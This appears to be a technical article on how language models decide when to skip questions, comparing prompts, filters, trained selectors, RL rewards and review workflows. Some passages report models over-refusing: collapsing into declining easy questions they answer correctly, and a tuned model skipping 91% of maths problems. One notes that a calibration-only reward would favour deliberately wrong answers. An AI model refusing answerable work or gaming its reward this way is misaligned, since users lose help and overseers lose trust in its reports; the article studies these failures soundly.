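The simplest system was a prompt that stated a threshold and told the model to answer only if its probability of being correct was above it, and otherwise to return "IDK". The second system made the model answer every question and, after calibration on 500 labelled questions, released only the answers whose P(True) was above the threshold. For the third, the researchers trained the model itself in four variants, A to D. The fourth used the same answers as the second but scored them with a trained checker, which Terven and colleagues call a selector.

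The last column of the table uses the earlier scoring rule, with 1 − t points for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for a skip. All figures are averages over the two thresholds, except the error rates, which pool the answers from both.

| | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 |
| P(True) filter, uncalibrated | 71.0% | 35.7% | −7.5 |
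| P(True) filter, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 |
| Trained model A | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.9 |
| Trained model B | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.1 |
| Trained model C | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.9 |
| Trained model D | 46.3% | 31.0% | −2.7 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 |
| Skipping everything | 0% | – | 0 |

Per 100 questions, the prompted model gave about 45 right answers and 34 wrong ones, so only 57% of its answers were right. A system gains points only if more than 65% of its answers are right at a threshold of 0.65, or more than 85% at 0.85. The model therefore lost about 6 points on those 100 questions at the first threshold and 22 at the second, and would have scored higher by skipping every question.

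Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 also had little effect, lowering coverage only from 78% to 75% on 200 of the questions. In the prompt's example of a skip, the question was which integer an unspecified person had privately chosen the day before. Nobody could answer that, so the model may have learned to save "IDK" for impossible questions.

### What the selector learned

To train the selector, the researchers had Qwen3-14B answer each of 2,000 training questions four times and labelled the 8,000 answers right or wrong. They then trained a small set of additional weights for the same model to predict the label from the question and answer alone.

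The filter and the selector judged the same answers, so any difference between them comes from which answers each one released. The averages don't show how that difference depends on the threshold.

| | Coverage at 0.65 | Error rate | Coverage at 0.85 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated filter | 40.2% | 23.0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Trained selector | 41% | 16.2% | 20.9% | 11.3% |

At the 0.65 threshold, the selector released about as many answers as the filter, with fewer mistakes. At 0.85, the filter released only 2 of the 2,000 answers, while the selector released about a fifth of them. Nearly all of the increase in average coverage, from 20.2% to 30.9%, comes from the 0.85 threshold.

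The selector scored 1.8 points per 100 questions more than the filter (99% interval 1.0 to 2.6) and did better in all three training runs. It also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78. More labels alone would not have produced these gains. Using the 8,000 labels to fit a logistic curve to the original P(True) left the score at 2.4 points, because logistic calibration doesn't change the order of the answers.

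Trained checks of this kind are older than the current models. In *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023) trained a model to evaluate its own answers, which raised the AUROC on CoQA from 0.75 to 0.80.

### Four ways of training the answering model

Variants A to D used reinforcement learning. The model produced a group of responses to each question (four in A, eight in B to D), and training made responses with above-average rewards for their group more likely. In A and B, each question always came with the same threshold. In C and D, it came with three thresholds in turn (0.60, 0.75 and 0.90). The reward was based on the stated threshold in A, B and C, but always on 0.75 in D.

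All four variants skipped far more often than the prompted model and scored close to zero, compared with −14 for the prompted model, so the training taught the model to skip. Which variant works best is less clear. B scored 0.8 points more than A, C scored 1.0 more than B, and C scored 3.6 more than D, but the 99% intervals for all three differences included zero. C beat D by 5 and 7 points in two training runs and lost by about 2 in the third.

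The training didn't clearly teach the model to follow the stated threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by 2.0 points in C and 2.2 points in D, even though D's reward never depended on it.

Some penalty for mistakes does seem to matter. In an earlier experiment with a different setup, the same team trained one version of Qwen3-14B with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which favors guessing. On TriviaQA, that version scored about 17 fewer points per 100 questions than one trained with the threshold-based penalty.

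### How the penalty cancels out

Terven and colleagues point out one way in which this kind of training can miss the penalty. The reward for a response is

reward = c − t × a

where c is 1 if the response is a right answer and 0 otherwise, and a is 1 for any answer and 0 for a skip. The training doesn't use this reward directly. It uses the advantage, which is the response's reward minus the average reward of the other responses in its group.

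If every response in the group is an answer, a is always 1. Each reward is then c − t, and the average of the others is their average c, minus t. Subtracting one from the other removes t:

advantage = c − (share of the other responses that are right)

The table works this out for four responses, first with no skip and then with a skip in place of one wrong answer.

| | Reward at t = 0.65 | Advantage | Reward at t = 0.85 | Advantage |
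|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two right, two wrong** | | | | |
| Each right answer | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Each wrong answer | −0.65 | −0.67 | −0.85 | −0.67 |
| **Two right, one wrong, one skip** | | | | |
| Each right answer | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Wrong answer | −0.65 | −0.88 | −0.85 | −0.95 |
| Skip | 0 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.18 |

If none of the responses is a skip, the advantages are the same at both thresholds, so the model learns nothing about the cost of a mistake. If one is a skip, its advantage is the threshold t minus the share of the other three responses that are right, which is two-thirds here. Training therefore slightly discourages the skip at a threshold of 0.65 and encourages it at 0.85, which matches the cost rule.

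This problem is worst for models that rarely skip, the ones that most need training. If a model skips a question 2% of the time, a group of eight responses contains no skip 85% of the time. Qwen3-14B already skipped about a fifth of the questions before training, so cancellation probably isn't the whole reason for the weak results, and Terven and colleagues don't claim that it is.

### Training that ends in refusing everything

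A group of only skips gives no training signal either, because every reward is zero. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training can push a model into this state and leave it there.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything lost points on average. Within ten training updates, the model's median probability of answering 500 easy questions that weren't in the training data fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01, although it still got 94% to 97% of them right when forced to answer. The probability stayed near 1 when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, so the penalties on those questions had taught the model to refuse easy ones.

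Developers usually add a second penalty that pulls the model back toward its original behavior. It didn't help here, because the reward and the penalty both affect the decision to answer through a factor of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01, so both weaken as p approaches 0. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way and recovered only after more than 6,000 updates.

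Che and colleagues also found that a common training method can change the effective penalty, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with three skips and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A right answer in its place would get +1.73. So the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the builder chose a penalty of 9 so that it would answer only above 90%. Terven and colleagues had turned this scaling off.

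Che and colleagues recommend having the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and applying the threshold only in use. The reward combines the correctness of the answer with the accuracy of the confidence. It needs both parts because rewarding accurate confidence alone would favor deliberately wrong answers. A model that answers wrongly on purpose and reports zero confidence has a squared error of 0, while one that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence averages 0.21. With the combined reward, the small model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%.

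### NQ-Open and the grading audit

Terven and colleagues also tested their systems on 500 questions from NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. The selector scored −1.2 points per 100 questions, better than the calibrated filter's −3.1 but worse than skipping everything. It released 9.5% of the answers, and 43% of those were wrong.

The selector's ranking held up on the new questions, with an AUROC of 0.79, but its probabilities were too high. Of the answers it gave more than a 65% chance of being right, only 54% were right. Of those it gave more than 85%, 66% were right. The researchers had calibrated the selector on TriviaQA, where the model is right more often, and didn't refit it for NQ-Open. Refitting it on labelled questions of the new kind would probably help, since the ranking still held.

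Part of the failure may come from the grading. The researchers audited 150 responses, with ChatGPT proposing labels and one person reviewing each. The grading program had marked 62 of the responses wrong, but the reviewer judged 40 of those correct. The sample deliberately mixed different kinds of cases, so these numbers don't give the program's overall error rate. Such mistakes could also have distorted the labels used for training and calibration.

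Correcting the grades of the audited responses left the selector's advantage over the filter on TriviaQA at 1.8 points. On NQ-Open, the selector's score rose to −0.4 (95% interval −1.5 to 0.6), so the selector may be about as good there as skipping everything. The other responses kept their original grades.

### TruthRL's three-way reward

Training looks more successful in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a skip and −1 for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. *TruthRL* trains two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B with documents.

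| | Right | Wrong | Skipped | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Reward of 1 or −1, with skips counted as wrong | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

The three-way reward more than halved the share of wrong answers and raised the share of right ones. Treating skips as mistakes produced slightly more right answers but almost eliminated skipping.

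TruthRL differs from the experiments by Terven and colleagues in several ways that could affect the outcome.

| | Terven and colleagues | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold implied by the reward | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Skip rate before training | 21% | 7.7% |
| Skip rate after training | 54% to 73% | 24.0% |
| Grader | Exact matching | A language model |
| Training questions | 504 from TriviaQA, without documents | CRAG, with or without documents |

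TruthRL's model had to learn only one, lenient threshold. Exact matching also penalizes right answers with unexpected wording, which could push a model toward skipping. The retrieved documents may also have helped, because a model can learn to read them better. Without documents, the same Llama model's share of right answers fell slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%, while its skip rate rose from 15% to 45%.

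Some of the contrast comes from the choice of score. Under the rule used by Terven and colleagues, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the Llama model with documents would have risen from about −20 points per 100 questions to about −0.4, close to the scores of variants A to D. Those thresholds are harsh for a model trained with a threshold of 0.5. But a builder who needs 85% accuracy probably won't get it from this reward, since only 74% of the trained model's answers were right.

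TruthRL also did worse than skipping every question on MuSiQue, a set of unfamiliar questions that take several steps to answer. After training, both models gave more wrong answers than right ones, with or without documents. But their scores were much closer to zero, the score for skipping everything, than before training. With documents, Llama's score rose from −60.5 to −0.9.

Training on examples instead of rewards can transfer much worse to other tasks. Wei and colleagues also tried R-Tuning, which teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to training questions it can't answer. After this training on CRAG, Llama skipped 91% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and the share it answered correctly fell from 83% to 2.4%.

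*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for a skip according to how well the model's sampled responses agree. This did better than a fixed three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets, without lowering accuracy.

### Rewarding the ranking

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to rank its answers instead of deciding when to skip. The model always answers and states a confidence. Training pools 1,536 responses to 48 questions and sorts them by confidence. More confident responses get larger weights, and the reward for each response is its weight if the answer is right and minus its weight if it is wrong. In a pool of four, the weights would be 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so a mistake ranked most confident would be penalized about eight times as heavily as one ranked least confident. The penalty is heavier because a confidence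 threshold would let that mistake through at almost any coverage.

The table compares this reward with two others on Qwen2.5-7B, trained on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

| | Accuracy at 10% coverage | At 50% coverage | Calibration error | Accuracy at 10% coverage, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.0% | 37.8% | 0.57 | 59.1% |
| Reward for right answers | 45.5% | 41.8% | 0.56 | 52.6% |
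| Right answers and calibration | 53.5% | 50.4% | 0.05 | 53.5% |
| Ranking | 66.0% | 57.2% | 0.24 | 62.0% |

Rewarding the ranking gave the most accurate selections, but the model's confidences were less well calibrated than with the calibration reward. On other datasets, the model trained with the ranking reward beat the untrained model by only 3 points at 10% coverage, and the other two rewards made selection worse.

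Luo and colleagues then applied the model to MedQA's medical exam questions, with a target of 75% accuracy. At the strictest possible threshold, a stated confidence of 1.0, the system released answers to only 38 of 1,273 questions (3.0% coverage). Eight of those answers were wrong, for an accuracy of 78.9%. By the Clopper–Pearson bound, the true error rate could be as high as about 35%, so the test can't confirm that the system meets its target.

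Mao, Durand and colleagues (2026), in *SelectLLM*, build selective answering into fine-tuning by optimizing the model's performance on the questions it would answer. They report better abstention than standard baselines on TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and MedConceptsQA, while accuracy stays high. But better selection with a threshold doesn't necessarily make a model better at deciding on its own when to skip. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports improved threshold-based selection and explicitly doesn't claim any improvement in spontaneous refusals.

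### Better answers or better skips

A trained model may make fewer mistakes because it chooses better which questions to skip or because it answers more accurately. To separate the two, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compared models trained with TruthRL's reward against the same models without that training. The models without it used a threshold to decide when to skip, set so that they answered the same share of questions as the trained ones. The comparison covered three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

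The TruthRL models skipped questions that the untrained models would have got wrong 84.3% of the time. When the researchers instead used a threshold on semantic entropy to choose which questions to skip, the figure was 84.6%. The two methods therefore chose questions to skip about equally well on average. The TruthRL models still made fewer mistakes because their training had improved their answers in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

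Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only to answer correctly and added a confidence threshold afterwards. The confidence score came from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. The table gives average error rates at the same coverage as the TruthRL models.

| | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, semantic entropy | 31.3% |
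| TruthRL | 26.9% |
| Trained for accuracy, semantic entropy | 27.4% |
| Trained for accuracy, probe | 26.0% |

The probe system's lead over TruthRL is small and uneven. Averaged over three versions of TruthRL's reward, the probe system's error rate was 5 points lower on Qwen3-8B but 0.3 points higher on the other two models. The stronger argument for a separate threshold is that the builder can adjust it. Zhang and colleagues retrained the TruthRL models with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for a skip, which correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. In eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by less than 5 points. Wei and colleagues found a larger effect on CRAG, where coverage ranged from 66% to 85%. Retraining can therefore change the skip rate, but the builder can't rely on it to do so.

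### When a separate checker is the better choice

A separate checker is better when the model already answers well enough but its confidence scores rank the answers poorly, or when different users need different thresholds. It also suits a builder who can't retrain the answering model. The selector by Terven and colleagues reads only the question and the answer, so a builder could train an open model to check a closed model's answers. However, Terven and colleagues tested the selector only on answers from the model it was built on.

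The selector can also be faster to train. The three selector runs took 1.9 hours in total on a single machine, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs, although preparing the candidate answers took extra time. But the selector needs labelled answers for training and calibration, and it adds a scoring step to every question.

Retraining makes more sense when the main problem is wrong answers, since a checker can't correct them. A builder who retrains should train for accuracy first and then refit the checker. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy training made Llama's own confidence scores much worse at ranking its answers on some datasets, but a probe refitted to the retrained model still worked well.

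## Using a skip flag where wrong answers are costly

A skip flag is much easier to set up than a trained checker, so it can be worth using even if it catches few errors. Whether it helps depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a skip.

### The range of costs in which a flag pays

The results that Yang and colleagues report for GPT-5.4 are enough to work this out. Out of 1,000 questions, GPT-5.4 gets about 314 wrong if it has to answer them all. With the flag, it skips 77 and gets 274 of the other 923 wrong. Suppose a skip costs 1 unit, the price of having a person answer the question correctly, and a wrong answer costs C units. Then

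- answering everything costs 314C
- using the flag costs 77 + 274C
- sending everything to a person costs 1,000.

Using the flag is cheaper than answering everything if 77 is less than 40C, which means C is above about 1.9. It is cheaper than sending everything to a person if 274C is less than 923, which means C is below about 3.4.

The upper limit on C depends only on e, the error rate among answered questions. Releasing an answer costs eC on average, while having a person answer costs 1, so releasing answers is worthwhile only if C is below 1/e. For GPT-5.4, that limit is 1/0.297, or about 3.4. The lower limit depends on w, the share of skipped answers that would have been wrong. A skip saves wC on average and costs 1, so skipping is worthwhile only if C is above 1/w. If a flag skips at random, w equals e, so the two limits are equal and no value of C makes the flag useful.

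The same steps give 217 skips and 115 wrong answers for the fusion method at its published threshold, compared with 197 wrong answers without skipping. The method's range is about 2.7 to 6.8.

| Total cost for 1,000 questions | C = 1.5 | C = 3 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, answering everything | 471 | 942 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| GPT-5.4 with its flag | 488 | 899 | 1,448 | 2,818 |
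| Fusion, answering everything | 296 | 591 | 985 | 1,970 |
| Fusion with the published threshold | 390 | 562 | 793 | 1,368 |
| Sending everything to a person | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Even within its range, GPT-5.4's flag reduces the penalty by at most 5%. This happens when C is about 3.2, where the penalty is 950 with the flag and 1,000 with either alternative. The fusion method's threshold reduces the penalty by up to 20%, when C is about 5.1.

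At C = 10, both systems cost more than sending everything to a person. An answer is worth releasing if its chance of being right is above 1 − 1/C, which is 90% at C = 10. The fusion method's published threshold amounts to about 68%, which suits a C of about 3, but the builder can raise it. The builder can only keep GPT-5.4's flag as it is or stop using it.

These limits assume reviewers are always right. If reviewers get a share h of questions wrong, the penalty for a skip becomes 1 + hC, and the limits become 1/(w − h) and 1/(e − h). With h at 10%, the range for GPT-5.4's flag moves to about 2.4 to 5.1. Review mistakes make it harder for the flag to beat answering everything, but easier for it to beat sending everything to reviewers.

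### Jobs that suit a flag

A skip flag works through any interface that returns text, including those that don't return token probabilities. It can also mark a problem in the input, such as a missing document or two records that contradict each other.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested whether models notice that the right answer is missing. American court opinions often cite a case with a short statement of what that case decided. Demir removed this statement from 5,314 passages and asked models to pick it from five candidates or choose "none". In the 1,670 passages where no candidate was correct, six general-purpose language models still picked one 38% to 86% of the time.

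The best of the six, Gemini 3.8 Flash, correctly chose "none" for 62% of the passages with no correct candidate and wrongly chose it for only 4.2% of the others. Demir also tested four cheaper models that return a probability for each option. With its threshold set to produce the same 4.2% rate of wrong "none" answers, one of them recognized 58% of the passages with no correct candidate, and none of the four did better than Gemini. So a strong model that simply chooses an option can do better than weaker models with an adjustable threshold, at least at one setting. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model in the test, recognized only 14%.

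In some work, "the evidence is insufficient" is itself the right answer. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, such as checking whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. In 150 cases, the correct verdict was that the record lacked data or was medically ambiguous, so the researchers kept these verdicts separate from the decision to send a case to a clinician. A builder can do the same by giving the verdict and the skip flag separate fields.

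A third field can give a reason for the skip, which helps route the question. If a document is missing, the system can ask the user for it, and if records contradict each other, it can send them to a person. But the model also generates this reason, so it may be plausible without matching what actually led to the skip.

Hard questions can go to a stronger model. In *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk*, Zellinger and Thomson (2024) arranged models in a chain. Each model accepts its answer if its estimated chance of being right is high, passes the question to the next model if the chance is middling, and rejects the question for the whole chain if it is low. They needed only 50 to 100 labelled examples to calibrate the estimates. They also found that questions that are hard for small models tend to be hard for large ones, so passing questions on helps only if the larger model's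 accuracy falls less than the smaller model's as the questions get harder.

The second model can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In *Evaluating fine-tuned, embedding-based, and zero-shot models for aspect-based sentiment analysis*, a specialized classifier sent its least confident 10% of Slovenian news items, 774 in all, to a language model, which corrected 45 and made 16 worse, a net gain of about 4 per 100 items sent. In a Serbo-Croatian test, the classifier sent 30% of the items, and the language model corrected 234 and made 190 worse, a net gain of about 1 per 100.

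### What a flag can't do

A developer can measure a skip flag's error rate but can't adjust it to meet a limit set in a contract. If a new regulation doubles the penalty for a mistake, the flag still skips the same questions.

An answer without a flag is not necessarily safe either. A green tick next to every unflagged answer would make mistakes harder to catch, and people often miss them already. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 patient encounters at clinics in Kenya. The model made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final record.

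Asking the model for a confidence number instead of a skip flag may not be enough either. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, studied how many values a bank could accept without human review when a model reads them from invoices and order forms. With a 10% limit on errors, the bank could accept only 0.1% to 7.0% of the values using the models' stated confidence, compared with 49% to 72% using a fitted score that combined 34 signals. These signals included image sharpness, the value's position on the page, agreement with a second model, and the stated confidence itself.

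In one case, Gemini mistook the time a document was printed for its date of issue and gave a confidence of 0.94, while the combined score was 0.08. A reviewer can also break the combined score down by signal and see, for example, that two models disagreed. This breakdown is easier to audit than the model's own written explanation.

Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, also built a confidence score for document fields by comparing two readings that tend to go wrong in different ways. In the top confidence band, 99.1% of the values were right, 25.8 percentage points above the average for all values.

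### Skipping on a flag or a low score

A flag can still be useful alongside a score. The simplest way to combine them is to skip a question if the flag is on or the score is below the threshold. The table adds a made-up score to flag A from the earlier 100-question example.

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag on, score low | 2 | 7 | 78% |
| Flag on, score high | 6 | 5 | 45% |
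| Flag off, score low | 7 | 9 | 56% |
| Flag off, score high | 55 | 9 | 14% |

The combined rule releases only the last group.

| Skip if | Coverage | Wrong answers released | Cost at C = 2 | Cost at C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 30 | 60 | 150 |
| The flag is on | 80% | 18 | 56 | 110 |
| The score is low | 75% | 14 | 53 | 95 |
| Either | 64% | 9 | 54 | 81 |

A group is worth skipping if its share of wrong answers is above 1/C. At C = 5, this cutoff is 20%, so it is correct to skip the first three groups, as the combined rule does. At C = 2, the cutoff is 50%, so the system should release the 11 flagged answers with high scores, and using the score alone works slightly better than the combined rule. At C = 10, even the last group has too many errors, and the builder should raise the score threshold or send everything to a person.

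The builder should also compare the combined rule with a stricter score threshold that also skips 36 questions. If the stricter threshold catches as many errors, the flag adds nothing. Some overlap between the flag and the score is likely. *Do Large Language Models Know When Not to Answer in Medical QA?* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2025) gave models an explicit option to abstain on exam questions and found that abstention tended to go with higher uncertainty in the models' token probabilities. The link was weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

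A softer rule uses the flag as one input to a calibrated score:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × s + d × f))

Here, s is the original score, and f is 1 if the flag is on and 0 if it is off. The fitted number d determines how far a flag lowers the probability. If d is −1.2, a flag lowers an 80% probability to 55% and a 97% probability to 91%. At C = 5, where the threshold is 80%, the flag would block the first answer but not the second. Fitting d requires flagged examples, and at GPT-5.4's skip rate, only about 38 of 500 labelled questions would be flagged.

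Demir's results support combining selectors when mistakes are serious. One rule rejected a language model's answer if a second model gave "none" a high enough probability. Another accepted an answer only if both models chose the same option. This second rule cut Gemini's wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items but raised needless reviews from 3.0% to 12.7%. The trade is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a needless review. The true threshold may be higher, because Demir doesn't count the reviewer's time on passages where the right statement really was missing.

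When the penalty for a wrong citation was five times that for a needless review, a combined rule had the lowest total penalty for every pair of models in the test. When it was ten times, the best rule for most pairs sent more than half of the items to a person.

### An acceptance test

Before the test, the builder should write down how much harm a wrong answer would do, any limit on the error rate, how many skipped questions reviewers can handle, and which groups need separate checks. The builder then chooses the prompt and the skip rule on development questions, freezes both, and runs the system once on new labelled questions. Reviewers should answer the skipped questions in the same interface they will use at work.

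The system passes if it stays within the limits and is clearly cheaper than both answering everything and sending everything to a person. The difference must be clear because a test only estimates both ends of the cost range. Suppose GPT-5.4's figures came from a test of 1,000 independent questions. With 95% confidence for each bound, the error rate among released answers could be as high as about 32%, and the share of skipped questions that the model would have answered wrongly could be as low as about 42%. Assuming perfect reviewers, the test would then support using the flag only if C is between about 2.4 and 3.1.

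Chatrath and colleagues ran a test of this kind. For each system, they chose a threshold on stated confidence using 375 cases, then applied it unchanged to another 375. They assumed that clinicians would correctly resolve 90% of the cases sent to them. A system passed if a lower bound on the share of cases that it or a clinician resolved correctly was at least 76%.

| | Accuracy alone | Sent to review | Correct with review | Lower bound | Clinician accuracy needed |
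|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No value is enough |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence ranked its answers less well. GLM-5.2 failed because its result was only just above the target, and so few cases went to clinicians that they had little room to improve it. Gemini gave only five different confidence values, and no threshold on them met the target without sending every case to review.

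The last column shows that GPT-5.6 Luna passes only if clinicians are right at least 89% of the time, so a review team slightly worse than the assumed 90% would make it fail. The lower bounds cover chance variation only in the unreviewed answers, because the clinicians' 90% accuracy is an assumption.

Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold to beat the target by 5 percentage points on the development cases. Across the targets they tried, 95% of the rules then passed on the new cases, compared with 46% without this margin.

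### People who receive the skipped questions

A builder most needs to measure the clinicians' 90% figure, because people may decide differently after a system declines to answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues studied this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI model estimated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the researchers hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead.

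The table covers only the decisions for which the system would have hidden its prediction.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed more of the needed ones. This happened even though the selector was almost ideal, since about 89% of the predictions it hid were wrong. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. The diagnoses the model did show may also have come to mind more easily.

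Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test this difference properly, and the experienced group also included more physicians. Still, the difference is a reason to train reviewers on what a skip means and to test the wording of the message.

Reviewers who are right 55% of the time could cancel out most of a flag's benefit. GPT-5.4 skipped 77 of every 1,000 questions and would have answered about 40 of those wrong. The reviewers would get about 35 of the 77 wrong.

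People may also disregard a warning. A trial in primary care clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, reviewed 1,000 red alerts a language model raised about clinicians' notes. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and didn't follow it in 23.2%. An expert panel rated 92% of the model's outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. These alerts were about the clinicians' work, not the model's doubts about its own answer. People could still respond the same way to a skip flag shown as a warning beside an answer, whereas withholding the answer at least forces someone to make a decision.

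### Monitoring after launch

The system should keep recording a forced answer whenever the model raises the skip flag, but hide it from users, and from the reviewer until the reviewer has decided. Otherwise, the builder can't tell whether the skips are still catching errors. If an output is malformed, the system can record it as missing, as Yang and colleagues did, instead of guessing what the model meant.

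Someone also has to check a random sample of the unflagged answers. Suppose the expected error rate is 5%, a reviewer checks 100 answers a week, and 10 or more mistakes set off an alarm. If the true rate stayed at 5%, the alarm would still go off in about 3% of weeks. If it doubled to 10%, the alarm would go off about 55% of the time in any week, and at least once in four weeks about 96% of the time. Jin and colleagues point out that banks already have to check samples of automatically approved items, which gives them a steady supply of new labels.

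The builder can measure the flag rate without labels, so they can check it as soon as a model or prompt changes. Rerunning a fixed set of questions is best, because the rate on live questions also depends on what users ask. On a set of 1,000 questions, for example, the hints in the personal-records test would have cut GPT-5.4's flags from 77 to 46.

Error rates and skip rates also need to be compared between groups. With hints, GPT-5.4's selective accuracy was 13.5 points lower for people with misleading self-descriptions than for people with stable habits, a gap that doesn't show in the overall figure. For insurance documents, *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking quality by document type and how often the system uses a general template because it doesn't recognize a document. It also suggests building a specialized template once a new format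 exceeds 5% of the volume.

A model can skip more questions than reviewers have time to check. In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, physicians took a median of 5 minutes to review a case. At that pace, reviewing GPT-5.4's 77 skips per 1,000 questions would take about 6 hours, the fusion method's 217 about 18 hours, and all 1,000 questions about 83 hours. If the queue gets too long, reviewers can use a score to put the riskiest cases first, but they can't rank skipped cases by the flag alone.

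High accuracy can require a lot of review. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested an image classifier, not a language model, on pictures of the digestive tract that differed in resolution from its training images. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 85%, but only when experts handled the 75% of cases with the most uncertain predictions. Among the remaining cases, the classifier detected only 61% of the abnormal ones. A monitoring report should therefore count missed problems and false alarms separately.

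Chatrath and colleagues also explain when a system needs a new test. If only the seriousness of a mistake or the reviewers' accuracy changes, the builder can recalculate from stored records. If the definition of a correct answer changes, the builder can regrade the stored outputs, as long as they contain everything needed to apply the new definition. A significant change to the model, its tools or the mix of cases requires new runs and another acceptance test.
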